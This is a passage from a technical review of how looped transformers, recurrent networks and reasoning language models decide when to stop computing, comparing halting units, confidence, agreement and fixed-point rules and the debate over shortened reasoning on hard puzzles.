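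These results complicate the test for premature halting, which requires that the right answer would have lasted. A network that stops at step 30, would have been right at step 32, and would have lost the answer at step 33 does not meet that requirement. A reasonable minimum is how long the same network usually keeps right answers on inputs within its training range. If that is only a step or two, the experimenter needs a task where lucky guesses are rare.

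In models such as ANIRA, each token can stop separately while other tokens continue to read its state. Zhou and colleagues froze the state at each position as soon as its answer was right. Even in the networks that kept 99.8% of their answers in normal runs, accuracy at the last position fell from 100% to 4.1%. Freezing each state two steps later restored it to 99.8%. The later positions needed updates that the earlier positions received after reaching their own answers.

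The same effect occurred in a maze network released by Bansal and colleagues. The network solved all 32 test mazes in normal runs, but none when each pixel was frozen as soon as its answer had settled. It solved 28 when pixels were frozen two steps after settling, and all 32 when they were frozen four steps after.

A token can stop with the right answer but too early for the tokens that depend on it. A test that continues only the tokens with wrong answers would miss this cause. One remedy is to store each token's finished answer separately and keep updating the token's state. This kept every answer right in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, but it saves no computation.

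### Best-step and chosen-step accuracy

The forced-continuation test gives two measures over a test set. Best-step accuracy is the share of inputs answered correctly at one or more of the steps checked, and chosen-step accuracy is the share answered correctly at the step the stopping rule selects.

Kuo and colleagues measured both on four tasks:

- binary addition;
- Dyck-1, a formal-language task with nested structure;
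- Unique Set, where the network lists the different symbols in a sequence in order of first appearance;
- Copy, where it repeats the input.

Looped transformers were trained on lengths below 20 and tested on lengths from 20 to 60, in intervals of five. An answer counted as correct only if every symbol was right, including the end marker. Each method was used to train 32 networks for addition and 18 for each of the other tasks.

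The four methods differ in how many steps the network takes in training. The fixed method uses 20 steps, and the length-matched method uses n, the input length. The randomised method draws a number within five of n for each example, up to a maximum of 20. At test time, the fixed method still uses 20 steps, and the length-matched and randomised methods use n.

The fourth method, RL-Halting, learns a halting distribution by trial and error. After each step, a halting unit takes the average of the token states and outputs a halting probability. Training draws one step from the distribution and scores only the answer at that step. The step becomes more likely if its loss is below the recent average and less likely if it is above. A small bonus for spreading probability across steps encourages the network to keep trying different ones. The limit is 20 steps in training and 30 in testing. In testing,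 the network uses the answer from the most likely step.

All figures in the table are averages over the longer test inputs. The spread is the standard deviation of best-step accuracy across training runs, in percentage points.

| Task and method | Best-step accuracy (%) | Chosen-step accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, fixed | 34.2 | 17.8 | 16.4 | 7.4 |
| Addition, length-matched | 22.1 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 9.9 |
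| Addition, randomised | 30.9 | 29.6 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Addition, learned | 45.0 | 39.2 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Dyck-1, fixed | 84.6 | 51.8 | 32.8 | 23.8 |
| Dyck-1, length-matched | 66.6 | 34.2 | 32.4 | 33.3 |
| Dyck-1, randomised | 88.2 | 85.4 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| Dyck-1, learned | 97.5 | 93.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Unique Set, fixed | 66.1 | 24.4 | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| Unique Set, length-matched | 78.5 | 64.5 | 14.0 | 17.5 |
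| Unique Set, randomised | 73.2 | 68.8 | 4.4 | 9.3 |
| Unique Set, learned | 82.8 | 77.5 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Copy, fixed | 62.3 | 33.0 | 29.3 | 27.7 |
| Copy, length-matched | 68.7 | 43.8 | 24.9 | 13.2 |
| Copy, randomised | 55.9 | 54.4 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Copy, learned | 43.2 | 41.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

Many of the fixed method's errors came from a poor choice of step. On Unique Set, its networks answered 75.6% of the longer inputs wrongly at step 20, but they produced the right answer at another step for more than half of those inputs. On addition with learned stopping, by contrast, the networks were wrong on 60.8% of inputs at the chosen step and on 55.0% at every step checked. About nine in ten of those errors were therefore failures of computation, which choosing another checked step could not have corrected.

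The Copy results show why the gap is misleading on its own. Learned stopping had a gap of only 1.9 points, but its networks rarely produced a right answer for the stopping rule to miss. The length-matched networks had a much larger gap and were still slightly more accurate at the chosen step.

### Why varying the training steps helps

On addition, the randomised method had a chosen-step accuracy of 29.6%, about twice the length-matched method's 14.3%. Both methods take n steps at test time, so the difference must come from what the networks learned in training. The answers of the networks trained with the randomised method changed less between neighbouring steps and stayed right over a wider range of steps, so stopping at the right step mattered less.

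Kuo and colleagues offer a simplified explanation. Suppose that the weight change suggested by training at k steps has two parts, one shared by all nearby step counts and one specific to k. Averaging over m step counts leaves the shared part intact while the specific parts partly cancel. If each specific part has a size of at most B, the squared size of what remains is at most

B² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m),

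where ρ measures how far the specific parts point in the same direction. If they are unrelated, ρ is 0, and averaging over 11 step counts leaves at most one eleventh of B². The argument explains why training becomes more consistent, but the shared part need not lead to a computation that works on longer inputs.

An experiment by Kuo and colleagues supports this account. In every training update, they scored the answers at all the nearby step counts instead of drawing one count at random. The spread between runs on addition fell to 3.9 points and the gap stayed small, so the randomness itself was unnecessary. Best-step accuracy was 27.6%, somewhat lower than with random draws.

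Average accuracy on addition rose when the number of steps varied by up to five either side of n, but fell again when it varied by up to ten. Varying the number of steps around a fixed count of 20 reduced the spread from 7.4 to 4.7 points and left the average best-step accuracy at 34.2%.

### How learned stopping responded to longer inputs

In the addition networks that used the learned method, the halting distribution shifted smoothly towards more steps as the number of digits increased, including beyond the training range. Kuo and colleagues examined the distribution up to step 60. It stayed spread over several steps, though it was narrower than a wide uniform distribution around the input length.

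This is evidence of step extrapolation, but correct answers became less common over the same range. Average best-step accuracy was still at least 90% at 30 digits but fell below 90% at every greater length tested. As in the decimal-addition experiments, it is also unclear whether the halting unit detected a finished answer.

A PonderNet-style halting unit did worse, averaging 29.4% best-step accuracy on longer additions, with a spread of 15.1 points between runs. Its halting distribution often collapsed onto almost one step, and the outcome depended on the order of the training data. Kuo and colleagues suggest a self-reinforcing cycle like the one Zhu and colleagues described for Ouro. Learned stopping avoids part of this cycle by giving full weight to whichever step it draws.

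Kuo and colleagues report only PonderNet's best-step accuracy, so the result does not show that PonderNet halts prematurely. PonderNet halting had worked better in Ibrahimli and colleagues' decimal-addition networks, but those networks output the units digit first and set a separate step count for each digit.

Learned stopping could fail in a similar way. Without the bonus for spreading out the probability, its distribution collapsed onto a few steps, and best-step accuracy on addition was 12.51%. Best-step accuracy includes later steps, so a bad choice of when to stop at test time does not fully explain the low score. The network had trained at too few step counts to learn a computation that worked on longer inputs. Too large a bonus also lowered accuracy, to 31.35%.

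A higher training limit did not always improve accuracy. Best-step accuracy was 26.26% with a limit of 5 steps, 48.70% with 10, and 45.00% with 20. A limit lower than the number of digits in many training examples was therefore not an obstacle, which suggests the block can process more than one digit per step.

### Why the gap is not a pure measure of stopping error

If both accuracies came from the same runs and the same range of steps, the gap would be the share of inputs for which the stopping rule missed an available right answer. Kuo and colleagues warn that their gaps do not meet this condition. The search for the best step ends at step n + 2, while the learned stopping rule can choose any step up to 30:

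| Input length | Last step in the best-step search | Last step the learned rule can choose |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 30 |
| 25 | 27 | 30 |
| 30 | 32 | 30 |
| 60 | 62 | 30 |

At lengths 20 and 25, the rule can stop after the search has ended. A right answer at step 29 would then count towards chosen-step accuracy but not best-step accuracy, which makes the gap between the two too small. At length 60, a right answer that first appeared at step 45 would count only towards best-step accuracy, even though the rule could not have chosen it with a perfect halting unit. Step 30 also receives all the remaining probability, which can make it the most likely step on a long input.

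The two averages also come from separate sets of available runs, so some of the difference may reflect which networks each set includes. The fixed method has no halting unit, so its gap is not evidence about how one behaves.

Even a properly matched gap between best-step accuracy and accuracy at the chosen step would include both stopping too early and stopping too late. A network that stops at step 18 when its answer is ready at step 22 adds to the gap, and so does one that stops at step 26 after losing an answer it had at step 22. Best-step accuracy also counts answers that are right at only one step. To isolate premature halting, an experimenter would have to count only the inputs whose right answer came after the chosen step and lasted.

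## Stopping rules based on confidence or convergence

When best-step accuracy is well above chosen-step accuracy, a different stopping rule could recover correct answers from the same trained network. The main alternatives to a halting unit stop the run when confidence in the prediction is high, when successive predictions agree, or when the network's state stops changing. These rules work on harder inputs only if confidence or stability still indicates that the answer is finished.

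### Confident predictions

Popescu and colleagues use three measures of confidence. The top probability is the probability of the most likely answer, and the margin is the gap between the two highest raw scores. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely the network spreads probability over the possible answers, so it falls as confidence rises. The network stops at the first step where the chosen measure crosses its threshold.

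If training scores the prediction at every step, it favors staying uncertain until the answer is ready. Halfway through a parity problem, the best prediction is 50% odd and 50% even, because a confident guess would have a higher loss on average. If the network behaved the same way on longer strings, it would stay uncertain for longer, and a confidence rule would let it continue. But training penalizes unjustified confidence only on the training examples. On a longer string, the network could become confident after its usual number of steps, with half the bits still unprocessed.

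Models can be confident in wrong answers even when the inputs are no harder than those in training. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tested a rule that stopped once the average top probability over the answer's tokens reached 0.5. Under this rule, models stopped after 1.2 to 1.3 steps on average and had accuracies of 4% and 1%, compared with about 80% when they ran all their steps. *SanSi* (2026) presents a looped model that chooses among given options. Its final confidence averaged 0.782 for answers that were wrong from the start and never changed, compared with 0.763 for right answers that it reached after changing its answer. A threshold high enough to reject most of those errors would therefore also reject many right answers.

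### Predictions that stop changing

An agreement rule stops the computation when successive predictions agree, regardless of how confident the network is. One version stops once the top answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. Another stops once the KL divergence between successive predictions is small. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) applied the second version to a looped language model that had no trained halting unit, ending the computation for each token once the divergence fell below 0.0005. The model took 3.5 more steps on average on questions about moral scenarios than on high school mathematics. Moral questions do not obviously need more steps to solve, so predictions may also settle slowly for other reasons.

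Stopping when successive predictions agree works well if every step changes part of the answer. In prefix sums, a network that settles the early bits before the later ones keeps changing its output until it reaches the end of the string, however long the string is. The same rule can fail on parity. If the prediction stays at 50–50 until the network has processed the last bit, successive predictions agree from the second step and the rule ends the run almost immediately. Requiring agreement over ten steps would help only on inputs where the prediction stays at 50–50 for fewer than ten steps.

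### States that stop moving

A fixed point is a state z* that the next step leaves unchanged, so z* = f(x, z*), where f is the repeated block and x is the input. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) introduces FPRM, a model that has no separate halting unit and runs until its state has nearly stopped changing. FPRM outperformed the Tiny Recursive Model on Sudoku-Extreme with less compute. This stopping rule is appealing for harder inputs because an unfinished computation should still be changing the state, even when the prediction shows no progress.

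A small change reliably indicates a nearby fixed point only under certain conditions. Suppose that each step shrinks the distance between any two states to at most a fraction c of what it was, with c below 1. The network then has exactly one fixed point for each input. If the last step moved the state by a distance d, the fixed point is at most

d × c / (1 − c)

away. With c = 0.5 the remaining distance is at most d, but with c = 0.99 it can be 99 times as large. A threshold that works on easy inputs could therefore stop a slower computation far from its end.

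Trained networks often lack this guarantee. *Efficient Parallel Samplers for Recurrent-Depth Models* (2025) notes that it is hard to prove that large looped models shrink distances in this way. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) found that the public FPRM model for Sudoku typically halts at a state that is not a fixed point.

A true fixed point can also give a wrong answer. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) maps two fixed points, one false and one correct, for a Sudoku puzzle that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model eventually solves. The state first approaches the false point and stays there for several steps before jumping to the correct one. A rule that halts the model when its state stops moving much could halt it during that pause. The model solved the puzzle in one or two steps when it started closer to the correct point, but when it started closer to the false one,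 it stayed there for many steps or never left.

The opposite failure is a state that keeps moving after the answer is ready. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied oscillations around correct solutions. If an oscillation shrinks by a factor r at each step and fades more slowly than everything else, it sets the pace for the whole state. The time to come within a small distance δ of the solution is then roughly

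ln(1/δ) / (−ln r).

For δ = 0.001, this is about 66 steps with r = 0.9 and 687 with r = 0.99. With r = 1, the state never settles. Park and Rusch removed the oscillation once, when FPRM was already near a solution, and then let the model continue normally. The model settled sooner and gave the same answer. Suppressing the oscillation before the answer had stabilized made the model less accurate, so some of the movement was useful.

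Step counts under a movement rule therefore include steps spent settling after the answer is ready. If such a rule runs longer on harder inputs, the extra steps may be spent settling rather than solving the problem.

### How a halting unit changes the computation it reads

An experimenter can add a confidence or convergence rule after training, so it cannot affect what the network learns. A jointly trained halting unit can, because it also weights the training loss. Popescu and colleagues separated this role from the choice of step by training some looped transformers with fixed weights:

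L = Σ πₜ · lossₜ.

The weights πₜ are the same for every input. One version weights all six steps equally. The other uses geometric weights, with 30% on step 1, 21% on step 2 and so on, and the remaining 17% on step 6. The comparison networks have a jointly trained halting unit and a PonderNet-style loss. The unit is either a single linear layer or a small two-layer network, and it stops the run when the cumulative halting probability reaches a threshold.

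The main task was MANO, with expressions of up to 10 operations and results taken modulo 23. The test expressions had the same range of difficulty as the training ones. The table gives the lowest average number of steps at which each combination reached a given accuracy. The confidence rule uses the margin between the two highest scores.

| Loss weights in training | Stopping rule | Steps for 95% accuracy | Steps for 98% | Steps for 99% |
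|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, geometric | Same step for every input | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Fixed, geometric | Confidence | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Learned, geometric prior | Linear halting unit | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Learned, geometric prior | Two-layer halting unit | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |
| Fixed, equal | Same step for every input | 4.50 | 6.00 | not reached |
| Fixed, equal | Confidence | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |
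| Learned, uniform prior | Linear halting unit | 4.49 | 4.49 | not reached |
| Learned, uniform prior | Two-layer halting unit | 4.30 | not reached | not reached |

The figures are averages over three training runs. Popescu and colleagues wrote "not reached" only when every run failed, so some averages may leave out failed runs. They also chose the best prior strength for each kind of halting unit, which favours the learned units.

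With geometric weights, the fixed-weight networks reached 95% accuracy in fewer steps than either halting unit, even when they stopped at the same step on every input. Part of their advantage therefore came from better early predictions rather than from adapting to the input. The confidence rule saved about one more step.

One network with fixed weights was 100% accurate after all six steps, and a confidence rule kept that accuracy with an average of 1.26 steps. Another network, with a halting unit, was 75.4% accurate with an average of 1.59 steps. Running it for all six steps would have raised its accuracy only to 76.1%, so premature halting explains little of the accuracy gap between the two networks.

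Convergence rules were less efficient on the same fixed-weight network. A rule based on the KL divergence between predictions took 2.32 steps to reach 99.9% accuracy. A rule based on how far the state moved took 5.80 steps to reach 99.5%, and the time spent checking made it slower than running all six steps without a rule.

All the methods were nearly perfect at computing the parity of strings of 1 to 40 bits, again the same range as in training. Networks with fixed weights and a confidence rule needed 1.24 to 1.30 steps on average, while those with halting units needed 1.42 to 2.37.

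### Locating the cause in frozen networks

The halting units could have done worse on MANO because they were bad at choosing when to stop, or because training with them had produced a worse computation. To find out which, Popescu and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted new halting units that could read the networks' states but not change them. They tried linear and two-layer units, with both a PonderNet-style loss and a loss modelled on Ouro's, which is based on whether one more step would improve the prediction.

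On the frozen fixed-weight networks, the new halting units came close to the last step's accuracy while using far fewer steps. This kind of unit can therefore learn a good stopping rule when the network's states contain good answers. On networks trained jointly with a halting unit, the new units did no better than the original. Using a larger unit or training one from scratch did not help, which suggests that the network's computation is the cause.

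The original units gave harder expressions more halting probability at later steps, but the predictions at those steps were often still wrong.

Fixed weights can damage a computation, just as weights chosen by a halting unit can. When geometric weights put 50% or 70% on the first step, later states deteriorated and the highest accuracy the networks could reach fell.

Popescu and colleagues do not take their results as evidence against learned halting in general, and the limited range of settings they tried supports that caution. If the prior's weight β were very large, the halting distribution would have to match the prior, and the joint loss would weight the steps as the fixed loss does. The gap between the two kinds of network should therefore narrow as β grows, but they tried no value above 0.1 for the geometric prior.

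### Mixed results on Ouro

The Ouro language models came with trained halting units, so Popescu and colleagues could change only the stopping rule. They compared the original unit with the best of several simple rules on six question sets for each of two model sizes, choosing thresholds on separate data. The best simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons, used fewer steps in seven, and did both in three. It gained at most 0.3 percentage points in accuracy, and its largest loss was 1.8 points, on a set where it saved more than one step. The best rule also varied between question sets, so a user could not pick one in advance.

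In the published table for versions of Ouro tuned for reasoning, a simple rule is the best choice in eight of twelve cases (seven according to the text). *SanSi* found a slight advantage for a halting unit over a KL rule, with 72.0% accuracy and 4.51 steps compared with 71.8% and 4.40 steps. In that model, the confidence and same-answer rules did no better than a fixed number of steps at any setting.

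None of these comparisons used inputs known to be harder than the training inputs, and Ouro's four-step limit leaves little room for longer runs.

### What the harder expressions measured

In an appendix, Popescu and colleagues ran their fixed-weight MANO networks on expressions with more than 10 operations. After each step, they plotted the entropy, the margin between the two highest scores, and the change in the state. Entropy stayed high for longer and the margin grew more slowly in expressions with more operations. The state also tended to change more between steps. The pattern was clear with geometric weights and noisier with equal ones.

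The appendix reports no accuracies or stopping steps for these expressions, and it leaves out the networks with halting units. The figure of 1.38 steps and the advantage over learned halting therefore apply only to expressions of up to 10 operations. Popescu and colleagues say that accuracy may decline beyond that range.

With a fixed threshold, a confidence rule would probably stop later on the harder expressions, since confidence grew more slowly on them. But entropy can also stay high because the network can't solve the expression, in which case it would run to the six-step limit and still give a wrong answer.

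### Known step counts in training, confidence at test time

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, measured accuracy beyond the training range with a confidence-based stopping rule. They chose tasks that a short program can solve by repeating one operation a known number of times. For parity, each repetition shifts the string by one place and combines the next bit with a running answer, so n bits take n repetitions.

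During training, the network took one step per input symbol. The loss scored only the answer after the last step, and the training data included no intermediate results. But the same block had to finish its answer in 7 steps on one example and 8 on another, which encourages it to learn an operation it can repeat. The network received the input again at every step, had no positional encodings, and output the whole answer at once.

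The training inputs had up to about 20 symbols. When given the right number of steps at test time, the parity networks were nearly perfect on strings of more than 40 bits. On binary addition and copying, the networks were almost perfect at 10 symbols beyond the training length, where ordinary transformers that wrote the answer one token at a time failed. The experimenters set the step count, so these results measure answer extrapolation.

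The confidence rule removes the need to know at test time how many steps an input requires. The network runs to a generous limit, and the rule picks the step at which the network gave its own answer the highest probability. This saves no computation, and a person still has to set the limit. Fan and colleagues mention stopping at the first step where the probability crosses a threshold as an alternative, which would save computation but would be more likely to accept an early answer that is confident but wrong.

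The rule was tested in two versions. One chose a single step for all test inputs of the same length, based on their combined confidence. Its accuracy was close to 100% on every task at the plotted lengths. The other chose a step for each input separately, as a halting unit would have to do. It worked almost as well on addition, copying, multiplication and Unique Set, but less well on parity and on counting the ones in a string.

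Separate choices worked on the four tasks where the networks kept their answers for some steps after solving the problem, even though they weren't trained to. The rule could therefore be slightly late without harm. On parity and counting, the answers did not last, so the choice had to be more exact. Pooling thousands of inputs averages out confident errors on individual ones, but a user with a single input can't do this. Training may also have contributed to the difference, since parity networks were never scored one step before or after the end and so never learned to be uncertain there.

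Fan and colleagues averaged over five training runs, but networks trained in a similar way can differ widely from run to run, as Kuo and colleagues found on binary addition.

### Final states that do not depend on the starting state

A convergence rule is of little use for a network that has learned to finish at one particular step. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) looked for networks in which the number of steps taken stops mattering. They call a network path independent on an input if it always ends in the same behaviour, whatever state it starts from. For example, repeatedly replacing a number x with (x + 1)/2 leads to 1 from any starting value, while repeatedly adding 1 gives a result that depends on the starting value and the number of repetitions.

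They measure this property with an alignment score:

1. The network runs on each input from its normal starting state until it has settled or reached a limit.
2. It runs on each input again, this time starting from the final state of a different input.
3. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two final states for each input, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction.

Anil and colleagues trained networks on 32-bit prefix sums and 9 × 9 mazes, then tested them on larger problems. The last column of the table shows accuracy when they searched for a starting state that would lead the network to a different final state.

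| Test | Network | Alignment score | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy from the worst starting state found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 mazes | Path independent | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 13 × 13 mazes | Path dependent | 0.32 | 87.1 | 0 |
| 64-bit prefix sums | Path independent | 0.99 | 100 | 100 |
| 64-bit prefix sums | Path dependent | 0.62 | 66.7 | 0 |

The path-independent networks could run for up to 500 steps, while the others stopped at 11 or 12, where they were most accurate. The networks also differed in how many steps they took in training, so the table alone cannot show that path independence caused the better results. Anil and colleagues provide stronger evidence by retraining 12 prefix-sum networks with half of the examples starting from random noise instead of zeros. Alignment scores and accuracy both rose. Randomising the training depth also raised both, while a penalty that pushed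 the final states apart lowered them.

Half of those 12 networks took only six steps in training. After the random-start training, they did poorly at six steps, but with many more steps they solved the 32-bit strings perfectly and the 64-bit strings almost perfectly.

The networks did not always settle at a fixed point. One maze network often ended in a small cycle of states and was still 99.98% accurate. Each step in these cycles typically changed the state by about 0.9% of its size on 9 × 9 mazes, 0.49% on 13 × 13 and 1.5% on 25 × 25. A rule that stops the network when the change falls below 1% would therefore typically work on the two smaller sizes, but on the largest the network would run to the step limit even though its answer was ready. When a run diverged instead of settling or cycling, its answer was usually wrong.

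The experimenters, rather than the networks, chose the number of steps, allowing 50 for 9 × 9 mazes, 400 for 25 × 25 and 800 for 59 × 59. The results are strong evidence that the answers extrapolate, and they suggest that a convergence rule would have something reliable to detect, but these experiments did not test such a rule. Veerabadran and colleagues tested one and got opposite results on mazes and curves.

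The alignment score can also be used to check single answers without labels, because the network was mostly right on inputs where the final states agreed. A false fixed point like the one in the Sudoku example would often fail this check, since other starting states lead to the correct one. In a related approach, *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) runs a model from many starting states and uses convergence to choose among the runs. With 64 steps, a single run per puzzle solved 93.0% of Sudoku puzzles and 88.9% of mazes, and 128 runs per puzzle raised these figures to 99.8% and 93.0%.

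Agreement between runs does not prove that an answer is right. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) varied how strongly a trained Sudoku model took in the puzzle at each step. At the trained strength of 0.47, the model's state reached a fixed point on 91% of puzzles. Above 0.7, every starting state led to the same fixed point within a few steps, but that point no longer solved the puzzle.

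## When a language model ends its answer or its reasoning

A language model that writes one token at a time also learns when to stop. Its vocabulary includes an end token, which follows each text in the training data. At every position the model gives this token some probability, and generation stops when the model outputs it. Models that write out their reasoning before answering have a second marker between the reasoning and the answer.

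The probability of the end token at a given position is a halting probability. If the model samples its tokens, small probabilities add up over a long text, as they do over a long run of a looped network. If the model always outputs the most probable token, the text ends only where the end token is more probable than any other.

A looped network overwrites its state at each step, while a language model can reread everything it has written, including its mistakes. A looped network also has a complete answer to read after every step, but a language model listing 255 moves must write them all before its answer is complete. Written reasoning is closer to looping, because it can have any length and the answer comes afterwards.

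Training also differs. When a model learns from text, the loss scores the end token like any other token, so the model learns to stop by imitation. Reasoning models usually get further training by trial and error. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Thinking?* that the reward in this stage typically depends only on whether the final answer is correct, not directly on the reasoning tokens. The reasoning can therefore be longer or shorter than the problem requires, as long as the answer is right.

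### Training with and without an end token

In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) tested whether learning to stop affects how well a model continues. They trained pairs of models on the same data, one with end tokens and one without. The models trained without end tokens cannot stop by themselves, so the researchers compared outputs at the correct length. They kept the other models writing by setting the probability of the end token to zero, much as the forced-continuation test switches off a stopping rule.

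The first task was to predict the next symbol in strings of nested brackets of two types. The models were small LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read one symbol at a time. The test strings were about ten times as long as the training strings. A prediction counted as right if the model gave the correct type of closing bracket more than 80% of the total probability it gave to closing brackets. The score was averaged over different distances between the opening and closing brackets, so doing well also required remembering opening brackets from much earlier in the string.

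| Deepest nesting | Training lengths | Test lengths | Score with end tokens | Score without end tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

The scores are medians of five runs, and all the networks were perfect at the training lengths. The score does not depend on when a network stops, so learning to stop must have made the rest of the computation worse on long strings.

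Newman and colleagues looked for the cause in the networks' states, which formed a separate cluster for each combination of open brackets. In networks trained with end tokens, the state also drifted from one side of its cluster to the other as the string went on. They call these stretched clusters length manifolds. On longer strings, the states piled up at the ends of the clusters or left them, and the networks became worse at moving from one cluster to the next. They propose that the state drifts because a network has to track its position to predict the end of the string.

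In the training data with a nesting depth of 4, no string ended before its 88th symbol, although all its brackets could be closed many times before that. A network that only checked for open brackets would have predicted far too many endings. The experiment therefore rewarded counting symbols more strongly than a task in which the sequence always ends when the answer is complete.

Even when networks were trained without end tokens, a linear classifier could detect from their states whether all the brackets were closed, and so whether the string could end. On the long strings, its median accuracy was 92%, 100% and 100% for the three nesting depths, compared with 90%, 95% and 97% for the networks trained with end tokens. This is a second case, after the frozen networks of Popescu and colleagues, where a stopping signal fitted after training worked well. However, this classifier detected only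 where a string could end, not where it actually ended.

The second task, SCAN, is to turn commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of up to 48 actions. Newman and colleagues trained on outputs up to a certain length and tested on longer ones. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were entirely correct, again as medians of five runs.

| Network | Longest output in training | With end tokens, stopping by itself | With end tokens, forced to the right length | Without end tokens, forced to the right length |
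|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 22 | 16 | 18 | 61 |
| LSTM | 30 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| LSTM | 40 | 85 | 95 | 100 |
| Transformer | 22 | 0 | 53 | 58 |
| Transformer | 30 | 9 | 78 | 89 |
| Transformer | 40 | 0 | 97 | 100 |

The transformers trained on outputs of up to 40 actions failed, almost entirely because they ended their outputs at the wrong place. Their accuracy rose from 0% to 97% when the experimenters controlled the length. The LSTMs trained on outputs of up to 22 actions had a different problem, since forcing them to the right length raised accuracy by only 2 points, while leaving the end token out of training raised it by another 43.

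The LSTMs with end tokens stopped too early when they were allowed to stop. When forced to continue, they tended to repeat the last action or add unrelated ones. Once the end token had become the most probable output, their states stayed in one cluster, which Newman and colleagues call a length attractor. Some of the errors at the 22-action cut-off occurred instead because about 80% of the test commands followed a pattern that was absent from training.

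The benefit of removing end tokens almost disappeared in German-to-English translation, measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation. LSTMs trained on sentences of up to 25 tokens scored 16.19 on longer sentences when they stopped by themselves. Choosing the best length for each output raised this to 20.34, and networks without end tokens scored 20.12. Stopping at the wrong place still lowered the score, but learning to stop no longer seemed to harm the rest of the computation. Newman and colleagues suspect that ordinary sentences contain other cues to their length, which both kinds of network learn. They also acknowledge that a model without an end token is unusable until something else determines when it stops.

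### Reasoning that shortens near the point of failure

For written reasoning, the most debated result is a fall in length on the hardest problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models from early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from it, and o3-mini at two effort settings. The models had to list the moves that solve four kinds of puzzle, with 25 attempts at each size:

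- In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of N disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, it swaps two rows of N checkers, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, it takes N pairs of people across a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be together.
- In Blocks World, it rearranges stacks of blocks.

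ANIRA's step count stayed flat on harder school mathematics questions. The reasoning models wrote more tokens as the puzzles grew, but their reasoning became shorter again near the size at which accuracy fell to almost zero. This mostly happened while they were well below the token limit. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Shorter reasoning alone does not show that a model halted too early. Shojaee and colleagues did not force the models to continue, so it is unknown whether longer reasoning would have reached a right answer. They did check the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote down while reasoning. On the largest puzzles, none of these solutions was right, and the model often settled on an early wrong one. When the prompt included a solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same sizes. Much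 of the difficulty therefore lay in carrying out the moves, and more time to search for a method would not necessarily fix that.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared shorter and longer attempts at the same questions. On the hardest questions, accuracy was low at every length. Length mattered most on questions that the model could sometimes solve, where accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of the correct attempts. The models set these lengths themselves, so the comparison did not test the effect of forcing a model to continue, but it gives little reason to expect large gains from this on the hardest questions.

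Accuracy on Tower of Hanoi can fall sharply without any change in how the model works, because errors compound over a long solution, as they did in Liang and colleagues' chains of relations. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, as Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) note in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. With 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles and 8% of eight-disk puzzles. Compounding errors do not explain shorter reasoning, however.

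### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, that the experiments had measured something other than reasoning. One objection is beyond dispute, namely that the models lost marks for not solving River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. The boat in the larger puzzles held three people, which makes them unsolvable with six or more pairs.

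The objection about output limits is weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens fits the full 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Most models failed before nine disks, and the eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the failures came well before the limit and suggests that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. The evidence for this is a replication posted on Twitter, in which a model ended its list of moves with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

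Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high, although there were too few trials for a firm estimate. The models could evidently write the standard algorithm, but writing it does not test whether a model keeps going through the thousands of moves needed to execute it.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They replied that the models usually made a wrong move long before the end. With eight disks, the first error came at around move 40 of 255, and the models failed River Crossing even with three pairs, where the solution has 11 moves. A model that only cut its list of moves short would not have made these errors.

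Another possible reason for the shorter reasoning is a change of method. According to Lawsen, commenters noticed that on large puzzles models skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the final list of moves. This would shorten the reasoning and could also cause more errors. The stopping decision might then be a result of the method rather than the cause of the failure.

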